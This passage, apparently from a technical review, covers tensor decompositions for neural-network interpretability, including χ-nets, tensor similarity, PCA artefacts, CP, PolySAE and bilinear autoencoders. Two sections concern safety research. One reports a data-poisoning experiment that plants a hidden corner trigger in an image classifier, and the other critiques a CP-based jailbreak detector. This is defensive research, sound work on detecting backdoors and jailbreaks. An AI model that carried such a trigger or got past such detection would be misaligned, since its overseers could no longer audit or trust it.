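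$$y_i = \sum_{j,k}\sum_{a,b,c,d} B^{(2)}_{ijk}\,B^{(1)}_{jab}\,B^{(1)}_{kcd}\;x_a x_b x_c x_d .$$

This is a tree tensor network. It contains two copies of $B^{(1)}$ because the second layer multiplies pairs of entries of $h$. Each further layer doubles the number of copies of the input, so $L$ layers give a polynomial of degree $2^L$. Appending a constant 1 to the vector lets the network use lower-degree terms as well.

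In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) call these networks χ-nets, short for "compositionally and hierarchically interpretable". They trained χ-nets on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. For images of 1,024 pixels, the full tensor of a three-layer network would have eight input indices and about $10^{25}$ entries. Nobody builds this tensor, because the layers define it with fewer than a million numbers.

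The table compares test accuracy with that of ReLU networks of the same depth. A linear model reaches only 23%.

| Layers | χ-net | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% |

Dooms and colleagues describe the accuracy as equal in their abstract and as near parity in the appendix. The second description is fairer, because the gap is 1.5 to 2.2 points and a χ-net needs four layers to match a ReLU network with two.

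### Ranking hidden directions across layers

The SVD of one layer can't show which of its outputs the later layers use. Suppose a linear layer multiplies its two coordinates by 10 and 1, and the next layer reads only the second. The first layer's SVD ranks the first coordinate on top, although it has no effect on the output. The algorithm for χ-nets, called ODT (orthogonalisation, diagonalisation and truncation), ranks hidden directions by their contribution to the whole tensor instead:

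1. Start at the input. Reshape each layer's symmetric tensor into a matrix with its output index as rows and its pairs of inputs as columns, and factor it as $RQ$, where the rows of $Q$ are orthonormal. Keep $Q$ as the layer and move $R$ into both inputs of the next layer. At the end, only the output matrix $U$ is not orthonormal.
2. Work back from the output. Start with $G = U^\top U$, and obtain the matrix for each earlier bond from the one above it:
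$$G^{\text{below}}_{jj'} = \sum_{p,q,k} Q_{pjk}\,G^{\text{above}}_{pq}\,Q_{qj'k}.$$
3. Take the eigenvectors of each $G$ as the new hidden directions. Each eigenvalue is the part of the full tensor's squared norm that depends on that direction.
4. Drop the directions with the smallest eigenvalues.

In the two-coordinate example, the first step moves the factors 10 and 1 into the next layer, which multiplies them by 0 and 1 respectively. $G$ is then $\mathrm{diag}(0, 1)$, so the second coordinate ranks first.

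The first step reduces the computation this takes. Because everything below a bond is orthonormal, the other branches of the tree contract to the identity and drop out. The running time grows with the fourth power of the hidden width, and the memory with the third. One layer's tensor is manageable at GPT-2's width but has 69 billion entries at a width of 4,096.

Truncation has an error bound like that of the higher-order SVD. The squared error is at most the sum of the squared errors from truncating each bond of the unfolded tree, which has 15 bonds for three layers. The relative error of the tensor therefore stays below 10% if truncation discards less than 0.067% of the squared norm at each bond. The bound doesn't cover the network's loss or accuracy, which Dooms and colleagues leave to future work.

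Their three-layer network had a hidden width of 256. They could remove about 70% of the hidden directions without losing accuracy, and about 90% with a small drop. They also calculated the effective number of directions at each bond, which gives little weight to small singular values. Bonds in the table are numbered from the input.

| Bond | SVD of each layer separately | ODT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.4 | 2.1 |
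| 1 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 229.2 | 5.7 |

The numbers near the input are low because about 90% of the norm of the first two layers' interaction matrices comes from products with the appended constant, which are linear. The network could have computed a polynomial of degree eight, but its first two layers mostly add up earlier features. This is consistent with the gain of only 1.6 points in accuracy from going from one layer to three. Without the constant, the effective number of directions was about 14 in every layer.

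Because the early layers are nearly linear, Dooms and colleagues could take the top eigenvector for each digit in the last layer and trace it back to the pixels. The resulting images look like typical digits. For the digit 5, the negative eigenvectors respond to a stroke that would close the top and turn the 5 into a 9. This simple tracing would not work in a deeper network that relied on products in every layer.

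Removing directions is a causal test of the ones dropped, but it doesn't test the interpretation of any that remain. ODT also shares two weaknesses with the SVD. Its directions at each bond are orthogonal, so they can blend overlapping mechanisms, and its ranking doesn't depend on which inputs occur. The loss dipped when about 90% of the directions had been removed, and Dooms and colleagues can't yet explain why.

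### Comparing two networks without data

Two networks can have different weights and compute the same function. In the earlier example, two bilinear units each compute $x_1x_2$, with the roles of $L$ and $R$ swapped. The cosine similarity between their flattened weight vectors is 0.33. The cosine similarity between their tensors is 0 before symmetrisation and 1 after.

*When Are Two Networks the Same?* extends this comparison to deep networks and calls it tensor similarity. For two networks $A$ and $B$ made of bilinear layers, the calculation starts with $G = I$ at the input and updates it at each layer:

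$$G \leftarrow \tfrac12 D_A\big[(L_AGL_B^\top)\odot(R_AGR_B^\top) + (L_AGR_B^\top)\odot(R_AGL_B^\top)\big]D_B^\top .$$

The two products in the brackets account for the symmetrisation. The trace of the final $G$ is the inner product of the two networks' tensors. Dividing it by the square roots of $A$'s inner product with itself and $B$'s inner product with itself gives a score between −1 and 1. One can also calculate the score for a single output, such as one image class, which the paper calls a slice.

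A further adjustment links the score to behaviour. For one bilinear layer without biases and with symmetric interaction matrices $Q$ and $P$ for the two networks, the average product of their outputs over standard Gaussian inputs is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x^\top Qx)(x^\top Px)\big] = 2\,\mathrm{tr}(QP) + \mathrm{tr}(Q)\,\mathrm{tr}(P).$$

The first term is twice the inner product of the matrices, and the second is the product of the two average outputs. With both terms included, the score is the cosine similarity of the networks' outputs over all Gaussian inputs, and calculating it requires no sampling.

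For deep networks, the method symmetrises each layer separately, because symmetrising over all the inputs at once would require the full tensor. A low score therefore doesn't prove that two deep networks compute different functions. Suppose one two-layer network computes $(x_1x_2)(x_3x_4)$ and another computes $(x_1x_3)(x_2x_4)$. They agree on every input, but the layer-by-layer score is 0 because no hidden unit of one overlaps with a hidden unit of the other. A score of 1 still proves that two networks compute the same function up to a positive factor.

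### A hidden trigger and a small language model

The most useful application would be finding behaviour that ordinary test data never triggers. The researchers trained a one-layer bilinear network on SVHN, then continued training after adding a small black diamond to the upper-right corner of 10% of the images and labelling those images 9. The network then classified 96% of images with the diamond as 9. Its accuracy on clean test images was 81%, so standard measures of performance did not reveal the change.

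They compared all the saved checkpoints with each other. The separation score is the average similarity between checkpoints from the same phase minus the average similarity between checkpoints from different phases.

| Measure of similarity | Separation score |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine of the weight matrices | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, slice for digit 9 | 0.43 |
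| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity beats both measures that an auditor could use without knowing the trigger, probably because Gaussian inputs vary equally at every pixel, so weights on a corner that clean images rarely use still count in full. The score for digit 9 is less impressive than it looks because the researchers knew which class to inspect, although an auditor could calculate all ten slices.

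The method also needs a checkpoint from before the attack, and it measures the size of a change but doesn't identify the trigger. A run with the same amount of extra training on clean images would show how much of the 0.24 comes from ordinary drift.

A second experiment on SVHN had a clearer expected answer. The network first learned the digits 0 to 4, then one more digit at a time. The researchers then continued training on all ten digits as a control, removed the 9s from the data, and put them back. In the slice for digit 9, the stage without 9s resembled the stages before the network had seen any, and both differed from the stages with 9s, including the control. Similarity of outputs showed this pattern much more weakly. The result is good evidence that slices can locate a change, at least in a one-layer network. Tensor similarity also showed that a network that learned modular addition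 kept reorganising after its validation accuracy had reached its maximum.

The language-model test used a two-layer transformer with attention but no MLPs and about 2.9 million parameters. It trained on 3.9 billion tokens from the Pile, a large text collection. To keep the model polynomial, its attention uses the product of two linear scores in place of a softmax:

$$\big(x_i^\top Q_1^\top K_1x_j\big)\big(x_i^\top Q_2^\top K_2x_j\big).$$

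Multiplying this by the copied vector, which is linear in $x_j$, gives a polynomial of degree five per layer.

Across 101 checkpoints, tensor similarity divided training into several blocks with sharp transitions, while the other measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. The model's predictions of short word sequences also kept changing through most of training, which fits the finer division. But nobody has identified what changed at each transition. The experiment shows that the calculation works on a small transformer and gives more detail than the other measures, but there was no known answer to check that detail against.

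### Gaussian inputs are not real inputs

Real images and text occupy a tiny part of the space that Gaussian inputs cover, so tensor similarity can detect an unusual trigger, but differences on meaningless inputs can also dominate the score. Two language models might behave identically on all real text and still get a low score because they respond differently to vectors that no text produces.

*When Are Two Networks the Same?* tests how much this matters with very small networks that had to find the second-largest of four numbers. The numbers came from nine distributions. For eight of them, tensor similarity had a correlation above 0.9 with the similarity of the networks' outputs. In the ninth, the last number was always −10, and the correlation fell to 0.61. That number was almost never the answer, so many weights had no effect on the output but still counted in the tensor similarity.

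The ninth case seems the most relevant to language models, where many combinations of inputs never occur. The high correlations are also less reassuring because the networks reached only about 50% accuracy or less on six of the nine distributions. A bilinear layer without biases gives the same output for $x$ and $-x$, so it could not solve the task on those six distributions.

One could replace the Gaussian assumption with the covariance of real inputs, as in the weighted SVD. The score would better reflect the network's behaviour on real inputs, but it would give less weight to rare triggers.

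### Would anyone train a multilinear model?

The main objection is that leading models are not multilinear. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* acknowledges that its method excludes most state-of-the-art architectures, especially for mechanisms that cross several layers. The method can't be used to audit an existing softmax transformer, so its practical value depends on whether people would accept a multilinear model instead.

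Some evidence suggests that using bilinear layers hurts performance only slightly. Informal training runs in 2026 compared four language models with about 500 million parameters on FineWeb text. Replacing gated MLPs with bilinear ones made almost no difference. The version that also had bilinear attention needed about 4% more batches to reach a loss of 3.0. Earlier work also found small gaps for bilinear MLPs.

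The comparison has several weaknesses. Bilinear attention added about 10% more parameters, and it ran more slowly because softmax attention has highly optimised code. The multilinear versions did much worse in runs at the size of GPT-2 small, but these runs may underestimate those versions because the training settings had been tuned for softmax attention at that size. Neither result shows whether the gap would grow or shrink in a model a thousand times larger.

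Bilinear attention might have an advantage on long texts, because reordering its matrix products makes computation grow in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. With heads of width 64, this saves computation beyond about 4,096 tokens. However, the matrix of attention scores then has rank at most 4,096, a limit that softmax attention doesn't have.

The models that perform well also differ from those that researchers have analysed. The 500-million-parameter models still normalise their queries and keys, which is not a multilinear operation. The language model in the similarity test is nearly 200 times smaller and has only one normalisation step, just before the output. An exact algebraic description would also not make a large model simple. With bilinear attention and bilinear MLPs, each block multiplies the polynomial's degree by ten, so twelve blocks give a degree of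 up to $10^{12}$.

For now, the strongest case for multilinear models is as test beds, where researchers can check an interpretation against an exact answer. They could also be useful for narrow tasks in which reliability matters more than a few per cent of training efficiency. Neither use requires them to replace the leading models. Researchers who find a mechanism in a multilinear model would still need separate evidence that it exists in a standard transformer.

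### Extra spaces inside a tensorised layer

A tensorised layer replaces one weight matrix with a small tensor network, usually for compression, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Engineers split the matrix's input and output indices into several shorter ones and connect the network's tensors by bonds. The bond length can differ from the rank of the matrix. An identity matrix has full rank, for example, but a suitable split turns it into separate identity matrices with bonds of length one.

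Hamreras, Singh and Orus (2025), in *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability*, argue that bonds also offer new places to look for features. Their "stack representation" treats the layer as a series of sparse linear layers. With two tensors $a$ and $b$, the calculation is

$$z_{i_2o_1\chi} = \sum_{i_1} a_{i_1o_1\chi}\,x_{i_1i_2}, \qquad y_{o_1o_2} = \sum_{i_2,\chi} b_{\chi i_2o_2}\,z_{i_2o_1\chi}.$$

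The intermediate array $z$ has the bond index $\chi$ as one of its modes. Applying $b$ before $a$ gives a different intermediate array but the same output, so one layer has several possible intermediate arrays.

To test whether bond features are meaningful, they trained a network on MNIST with a tensorised layer whose bond had length 32. For each image, they averaged $z$ over its other two modes, which left 32 numbers. For each number, they took the 100 images where it was highest and the 100 where it was lowest, calculated the share of the most common digit in each group, and recorded the larger share.

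Several bond features reached a purity of 100%, and the average was 83%. But the average was 93% in a control network that replaced the tensorised layer with two ordinary linear layers and had an intermediate width of 32. Both networks had a test accuracy of about 98%. Hamreras and colleagues conclude that bond features are not inherently more class-selective than those of a dense layer. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the tensorised layer, since each of its features is an average of 32 numbers and averaging can hide selective ones. Still, the result gives no reason to prefer bond features, and it is more credible because it comes from advocates of the method.

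In a second test, Hamreras and colleagues counted how many digits each feature responds to. They standardised each feature's average activation across the ten digits and counted a response when it was more than a chosen number of standard deviations from the mean. At one standard deviation, nearly every bond feature responded to several digits. At two standard deviations, every feature that still responded did so to only one digit. Much of this change follows from the standardisation, because the squares of the ten standardised values sum to 10, so at most two values can exceed 2 in absolute value. The control network gave almost the same results at every threshold.

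Individual bond features also depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates because of gauge freedom, and a different choice would generally change their purities. The same is true of the control's intermediate layer.

Hamreras and colleagues base the rest of their case on the number of internal spaces and the different ways of ordering them. They suggest, for example, tensorising a sparse autoencoder so that the features for "red" and "blue" share a tensor for colour and differ only in lower tensors. The MNIST experiments don't test this proposal.

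## What do decompositions of activations show?

Researchers also decompose recorded activations. A pattern they find may already be in the data, for example if one group of prompts is longer than another. It may belong to the representation, the way the trained network encodes the data. Or it may be part of the computation, meaning later layers use it. Running an untrained network on the same text helps identify patterns that come from the data, but only an intervention can show that later layers use a pattern.

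### What variance measures

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the SVD of a centred activation matrix. The matrix has one row per token and one column per coordinate. After subtracting each column's mean, we take

$$X_c = U S V^\top .$$

The columns of $V$ are the principal directions, and with $n$ tokens the variance along $v_i$ is $\sigma_i^2/n$. The tokens differ most along the first direction. Without centring, the first direction often points towards the average activation.

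The variance of activations depends on the sample of text and on earlier layers, but not on the weights of later layers. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another, and the next layer multiplies the first coordinate by 0 and the second by 100. The first principal component has 99.99% of the variance, but all the variation in the next layer's output comes from the second component. The ordinary SVD of a weight matrix depends only on the weights, which is why the covariance-weighted SVD combines weights and inputs.

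PCA, like any SVD, can't return more directions than the activations have dimensions. Dooms and Gauderis add in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) that activations typically span all of these dimensions, so a low-rank approximation can miss much of their structure.

### SVCCA and its critics

In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) used the SVD to compare two layers' activations on the same inputs. They kept enough principal components of each layer to explain 99% of its variance, then applied canonical correlation analysis. This finds the pair of directions, one in each layer, whose projections correlate most strongly, then a second pair whose projections are uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The similarity score is the average of these correlations. By this measure, layers near the input reached their final form earlier in training than layers near the output.

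Averaging the canonical correlations gives each pair of directions the same weight, regardless of how much of the variance it accounts for. A more basic problem is that canonical correlations stay the same under any invertible linear map of the activations. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved that a measure with this property can't distinguish between layers that have more neurons than there are inputs, because linear combinations of so many neurons can match any pattern across the inputs. SVCCA's truncation step only partly avoids this. In their tests on networks trained from different starting weights, SVCCA usually failed to match a layer with its counterpart, while their own measure, CKA, nearly always succeeded.

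CKA gives more weight to directions with high variance, so it can miss the loss of directions with low variance. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) found in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that CKA could stay high after they removed all but the largest principal components, even when this harmed classifiers trained on the representation. Scores like CKA compare representations on a sample of inputs and don't show whether two networks use those representations in the same way.

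### Waves that come from nowhere

PCA can also produce striking patterns from noise. Consider a random walk in a space with many dimensions, where every step has the same length and an independent random direction. If we apply PCA to the $T$ points of a long walk, the position along component $k$ at step $t$ is approximately proportional to

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k t}{T}\right), \qquad \text{with a share } \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2} \text{ of the variance.}$$

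In PCA of a high-dimensional random walk, the first component is half a cosine wave with 61% of the variance, and the second is a full wave with 15%. Plotting the second against the first gives a parabola, since $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein derived these curves in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018). Shinn (2023), in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, showed that smoothness alone can cause such waves in data that don't oscillate. Ordinary cross-validation doesn't reveal that the waves are artifacts, because equally smooth held-out data produce the same waves.

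This matters for transformers because the residual stream is a running sum. If we follow one token through the layers and apply PCA, we should expect an arc even if the layers' outputs are unrelated. As a control, we can replace each layer's contribution with a random vector of the same length, add the vectors up and apply PCA, repeating this many times with new random vectors. If the real components look like the simulated ones, the arc shows only that contributions accumulate. A quicker check is to repeat the PCA on only the first half of the trajectory. This halves the period of an artefact, which is proportional to $T$, but doesn't change the period of a real oscillation.

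### One profile per mode

If we record activations for many prompts at every layer, the result is a tensor with modes for prompts, layers and hidden units. PCA requires flattening two of these modes into one. CP keeps them separate:

$$X_{p\ell u} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{R} a_{pr}\, b_{\ell r}\, c_{ur}.$$

Each component $r$ has one profile per mode. The profile $a_r$ gives the component's strength in each prompt, $b_r$ gives its strength in each layer, and $c_r$ gives its direction among the hidden units. Unlike principal components, the profiles needn't be orthogonal. Under Kruskal's condition, the profiles in an exact decomposition are unique up to order and scaling.

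This use of CP became popular in neuroscience under the name tensor component analysis. *Unsupervised Discovery of Demixed, Low-Dimensional Neural Dynamics across Multiple Timescales through Tensor Component Analysis* (Williams, Kim and colleagues, 2018) arranges recordings by neuron, time within a trial, and trial. Each component describes a group of neurons, their shared time course, and how strongly that pattern appears in each trial. Changes in that strength across trials can reveal learning. The paper applies the method to data from mice, a macaque and artificial networks.

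Trials in such experiments usually begin with a common event, so the tenth moment of one trial corresponds to the tenth moment of another. Token positions in different prompts don't correspond in this way. Suppose one hidden unit responds to a name, which is the first token in prompt 1, the second in prompt 2, and so on up to prompt 10. The unit's prompt-by-token slice is a 10 × 10 identity matrix, which needs ten CP terms. If we shift the prompts so that the names line up, one term is enough. Using only the last token of each prompt avoids the problem but discards the activations at all the other tokens.

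Centring and scaling also affect the decomposition. Subtracting the mean over prompts from each layer–unit combination only centres the prompt profiles $a_r$, so it doesn't increase the number of terms. Subtracting one overall average from every entry can add a term unrelated to the network. If activations in the last layer are ten times as large as those in the first, they count a hundred times as much in the squared error. Dividing each layer by its own typical size corrects this and preserves the form of the decomposition, because it only rescales the entries of $b_r$. Dividing each layer–unit combination by its own standard deviation generally doesn't preserve it.

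The analyst must also choose the number of components, as in any CP fit. A CP component has the same direction in every layer, so a feature that lies along (1, 0) in one layer and (0, 1) in the next takes two terms. These terms have the same prompt profile, so the decomposition isn't unique.

### CP as a jailbreak detector

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) used CP to tell jailbreaks from harmless prompts. For each layer, they stacked the activations into a prompt × token × hidden-unit tensor and fitted 20 components. They then trained a small classifier on the strengths of these components in each prompt. They did this separately for attention outputs and whole-layer outputs.

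Kadali and Papalexakis tested eight models with 2.8 to 8 billion parameters, including base models, versions trained to follow instructions, one whose refusals had been disabled, and Mamba, which isn't a transformer. The classifiers achieved high F1 scores in all of them, often from early layers onwards. They plot the scores layer by layer but don't give them as numbers, and they report no detection results on a separate test set.

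The missing baselines matter more than the exact scores. A classifier that used only prompt length, word counts or the first 20 principal components might do as well. Length is a particular worry because shorter prompts need padding to fill the token mode, and a component can easily pick up where the padding begins. The early separation could also reflect differences in wording, which would appear early too, though Kadali and Papalexakis interpret it as a sign that the models encode adversarial intent soon after the input. The separation also appears in base models, which have no safety training to get around.

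It is also uncertain whether the result generalises, because the dataset consisted mainly of jailbreaks written as instructions and contained none produced by automated optimisation, which the researchers leave to future work. They also caution that a layer where the prompts separate well doesn't necessarily cause the jailbreak. So far, the result shows that a difference between two sets of prompts is still present in the activations, but not that the models represent jailbreaks as such or that CP finds anything that simpler methods would miss.

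### PolySAE: products of features

An ordinary sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation by adding feature directions. If "star" and "coffee" are both active, it adds the same two directions whether the text is about Starbucks or about an astronomer's breakfast. The autoencoder can give Starbucks a feature of its own, but that feature doesn't show how the concept relates to the other two. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, keep the usual encoder, which turns an activation into a sparse list of feature strengths $z$, and add products of features to the decoder:

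$$\hat{x} = b + Az + \lambda_2\, C_2\,(p\odot p) + \lambda_3\, C_3\,(p\odot p\odot p), \qquad p = U^\top z .$$

The matrix $U$ compresses thousands of feature strengths $z_i$ into a short vector $p$, typically with 64 entries. Multiplying out $p \odot p$ gives a term for every pair $z_i z_j$, which is non-zero only if both features are active. The table of pairwise interactions is therefore a CP decomposition with 64 terms, so the roughly 134 million pairs among 16,384 features share at most 64 independent output directions. For GPT-2 small, these interaction terms add about 3% to the autoencoder's parameters.

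Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with ordinary autoencoders on four language models, using three ways of enforcing sparsity. They tested how well a classifier could recognise labelled properties of a text, such as its language or topic, from the one or five most relevant features. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the three sparsity methods.

| Model | Ordinary, 1 feature | PolySAE, 1 feature | Ordinary, 5 features | PolySAE, 5 features |
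|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 66.2 | 77.9 | 80.5 | 84.6 |
| Pythia-410M | 66.8 | 76.3 | 77.8 | 86.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.3 | 76.8 | 78.6 | 87.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.5 | 67.8 | 78.0 | 78.4 |

The average gain is about 8 points with one feature and 5.5 with five, and it nearly disappears in the largest model. The ordinary autoencoder therefore also captures some of the information that PolySAE puts into one feature, but spreads it over several. Reconstruction error was slightly higher in seven of the twelve comparisons, lower in three and unchanged in two.

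It isn't clear that the products cause the gain, because PolySAE also forces the linear part of the decoder through $U$, whose columns must be orthonormal. Requiring orthonormal columns raised the F1 score on GPT-2 from 75.0 to 77.9, but every version in that comparison included products. A version with the same constraints but without the products ($\lambda_2 = \lambda_3 = 0$) would show how much the products contribute.

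The evidence that the products represent composed meanings is weaker still. The strength of an interaction had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the two features occurred together, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of ordinary features. Koromilas and colleagues take the low correlation as a sign of composition, but random interaction weights would also have a correlation near zero. The 0.82 is also to be expected, because covariance and co-occurrence are calculated from the same activations. A language model judged 12% of 70,000 interacting pairs to be highly interpretable, but without scores for randomly paired features we can't tell whether 12% is high.

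The paper also reports a causal test, in which adding the directions for "canada" and "oil" to GPT-2's residual stream made it complete a sentence about a cross-border pipeline with "Keystone XL". PolySAE's directions did better than an ordinary autoencoder's for 21 of 27 such concepts. However, the researchers added only the two single-feature directions, without the product, so the test supports the linear part of the decoder. PolySAE's features match human labels better in most of these models, which is a finding about the representation, but nobody has yet shown that the models compute with the products.

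### Bilinear autoencoders: curved sets of activations

Some concepts may not correspond to a single direction. Suppose a model places the twelve months on a circle, with January at (1, 0), April at (0, 1) and July at (−1, 0). Projecting onto January's direction gives 1, 0 and −1 for these months, so no single linear feature responds to all twelve. The quadratic function $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ equals 1 for every month. An ordinary sparse autoencoder would need several features, each covering part of the circle.

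A bilinear autoencoder uses such quadratic functions as its features. Each feature computes $z_i = x^\top W_i x$, as a bilinear layer does, and the decoder combines the same matrices to approximate the table of all products of two coordinates:

$$xx^\top \approx \sum_i z_i W_i .$$

For a 1,024-dimensional activation, this table has about a million entries, but it doesn't have to be built during training. The squared error equals $z^\top K z - 2\,z^\top z + \lVert x\rVert^4$, where $K$ contains the dot products between the matrices $W_i$. As with a bilinear layer, $x$ and $-x$ give the same result. The eigenvectors of $W_i$ show which subspace a feature responds to.

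Dooms and Gauderis trained such autoencoders on layer 18 of a small Qwen3 model, combined features that interacted strongly, and plotted activations in the three most important dimensions of each combination. They inspected about 50 candidates. Most concepts looked mainly linear, but roughly half of the candidates also showed some nonlinear structure. For example, the first digits of years formed an off-centre circle. They presented the plots they found most interesting.

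Some of the shapes may be artefacts of selection, because the plots show only the quarter of the inputs with the highest activations. If we sample points from a standard two-dimensional Gaussian and keep the quarter with the largest $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, every remaining point is more than 1.66 from the centre, so the plot shows a ring that the full sample doesn't have. This selection wouldn't explain an off-centre circle or an orderly arrangement of years around it. Applying the same procedure to Gaussian data with the same covariance as the activations would show which shapes it does explain.

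A follow-up paper, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026), compared three versions of the bilinear autoencoder on Qwen3.5-0.8B. Each feature could be a single product of two linear functions in the first version, a sparse mixture of such products in the second, and any mixture in the third. Reconstruction improved from each version to the next. In most layers and versions, the bilinear autoencoders also had lower error than an ordinary sparse autoencoder with 32 active features per token. For this comparison, Dooms and colleagues converted the ordinary autoencoder's error to the space of products, which roughly doubles it.

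That comparison favours the bilinear versions because they were trained on the products directly and have no fixed limit on how many of their 8,192 features are active at once. They have only a penalty that encourages each feature to be selective, so the comparison does not show a gain at equal sparsity. Comparing the bilinear versions with each other is fairer, though the more flexible ones can fit the data more easily.

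Most features in the sparse-mixture version needed five dimensions or fewer, while those in the unrestricted version used many more, so the low dimension comes partly from the restriction. Individual features were also unstable: between autoencoders that differed only in their sparsity penalty, they agreed by just 15–50%, although the overall reconstructions agreed by more than 90% at similar levels of sparsity. As with Tucker, the shared subspace is better determined than its parts. These autoencoders show geometry in the representation, but Dooms and colleagues leave causal tests of the features to future work.

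### Fillers and roles

"The chef will see the actor" and "the actor will see the chef" contain the same words, so adding up one vector per word gives the same result for both. Paul Smolensky proposed tensor product representations in 1990 to solve this problem. Each word, or filler, has a vector $f_i$, each position in the structure, or role, has a vector $r_i$, and the sentence is the sum of their outer products:

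$$\sum_i f_i r_i^\top .$$

For example, let "chef" be (1, 2), "actor" (3, 1), the subject role (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying either matrix by (1, 0) returns its subject. This works for any linearly independent role vectors, but if they aren't orthonormal, one has to multiply by vectors other than the role vectors.

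Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested whether real activations have this form. They flattened the sum into a vector, applied a learned linear map, and trained the whole formula to predict activations. The activations came from sentences with the template "the [subject] will [verb] the [object]", using 77 occupations and 5 verbs. For three language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, the formula explained over 60% of the variance in activations at the full stop. For three models designed to produce sentence embeddings, it explained over 90%.

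Zhang and McCoy then tested causation by activation patching, which replaces an activation from one prompt with the corresponding activation from another. Each prompt restated a sentence in the passive and left out the original subject for the model to supply. They calculated the change from the formula, as the difference between two fillers in the subject role, instead of copying an activation from a second prompt. The effects on the model's answer were almost identical to those of ordinary patching across layers and token positions, with correlations above 0.999 in all three language models.

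This is causal evidence, but it supports a broader hypothesis than tensor products. In the patching experiment, fillers had 128 dimensions and roles had 4, so all 82 words and 3 roles could have linearly independent vectors. The learned map can then assign any activation vector to each combination of word and role. The formula is therefore no more restrictive than adding vectors from a table of 159 separate vectors (77 subjects, 77 objects and 5 verbs). Such a table fits the linear view of features just as well, with "chef as subject" and "chef as object" as unrelated features.

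A tensor product representation also implies that a word has the same filler in different roles. The evidence for this comes from an exploratory experiment in which Zhang and McCoy left some combinations of word and role out of the training data and found that the formula still predicted activations for them. The subject is always the first noun in the fixed template, however, so the roles could be positions in the sentence rather than grammatical functions. A stricter causal test would fit the formula without examples of "chef" as a subject, calculate the representation of that combination from the word's other uses, and check whether patching it in makes the model answer "chef". Varying the word order as well would show whether the role follows grammar or position.

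## Can low-rank parts recover a learned algorithm?

Nobody knows the true parts of a language model, so we can't check directly whether a decomposition has found them. We can check this in small networks trained on tasks with a known algorithm. The best-studied task is addition modulo a prime $p$, which works like adding hours on a clock with $p$ hours. With $p = 7$, for example, 5 + 4 = 2.

### The addition table as a tensor

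Let $T_{abc}$ be 1 if $a + b = c$ modulo $p$, and 0 otherwise. For $p = 113$, this tensor has about 1.44 million entries, of which 12,769 are 1. To decompose it, let $\omega = e^{2\pi i/p}$, so that multiplying by $\omega$ rotates a complex number by $1/p$ of a full turn. If $n$ is a multiple of $p$, then $\omega^{kn} = 1$ for every $k$. Otherwise the $p$ numbers $\omega^{0}, \omega^{n}, \dots, \omega^{(p-1)n}$ are spread evenly around a circle and add up to zero. Setting $n = a + b - c$ gives

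$$T_{abc} = \frac1p\sum_{k=0}^{p-1}\omega^{ka}\,\omega^{kb}\,\omega^{-kc}.$$

This is a CP decomposition with $p$ terms, one for each frequency $k$. No CP decomposition of $T$ has fewer terms, because unfolding $T$ along any mode gives a matrix of rank $p$. The decomposition is also unique, because the $p$ waves are linearly independent in every mode, which satisfies Kruskal's condition.

Jennrich's algorithm finds these waves with no Fourier analysis built in. Multiplying the slice for $c = 1$ by the inverse of the slice for $c = 0$ gives the matrix that shifts every number by one. Its eigenvectors are the Fourier waves, and its eigenvalues are $p$ different powers of $\omega$.

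A network's weights are real numbers, so we have to combine the terms for $k$ and $p - k$, which are complex conjugates. With $w_k = 2\pi k/p$, they add up to $\frac2p\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. Writing $A$, $B$ and $C$ for $w_ka$, $w_kb$ and $w_kc$, the usual identities expand this cosine into four products of sines and cosines, but three products are enough:

$$\cos(A+B-C) = \frac43\sum_{j=0}^{2}\cos\!\Big(A-\frac{2\pi j}{3}\Big)\cos\!\Big(B-\frac{2\pi j}{3}\Big)\cos\!\Big(C-\frac{4\pi j}{3}\Big).$$

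Two real products can't do it. In the sine and cosine coordinates of $A$ and $B$, the slices for $\cos C$ and $\sin C$ are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

and multiplying the second by the inverse of the first gives a 90° rotation, which has no real eigenvectors. For $p = 113$, the 113 complex terms therefore become $1 + 3\times56 = 169$ real ones. The real terms are also not unique. Shifting all the angles for $A$ by $s$, those for $B$ by $t$ and those for $C$ by $s+t$ gives another exact set of three.

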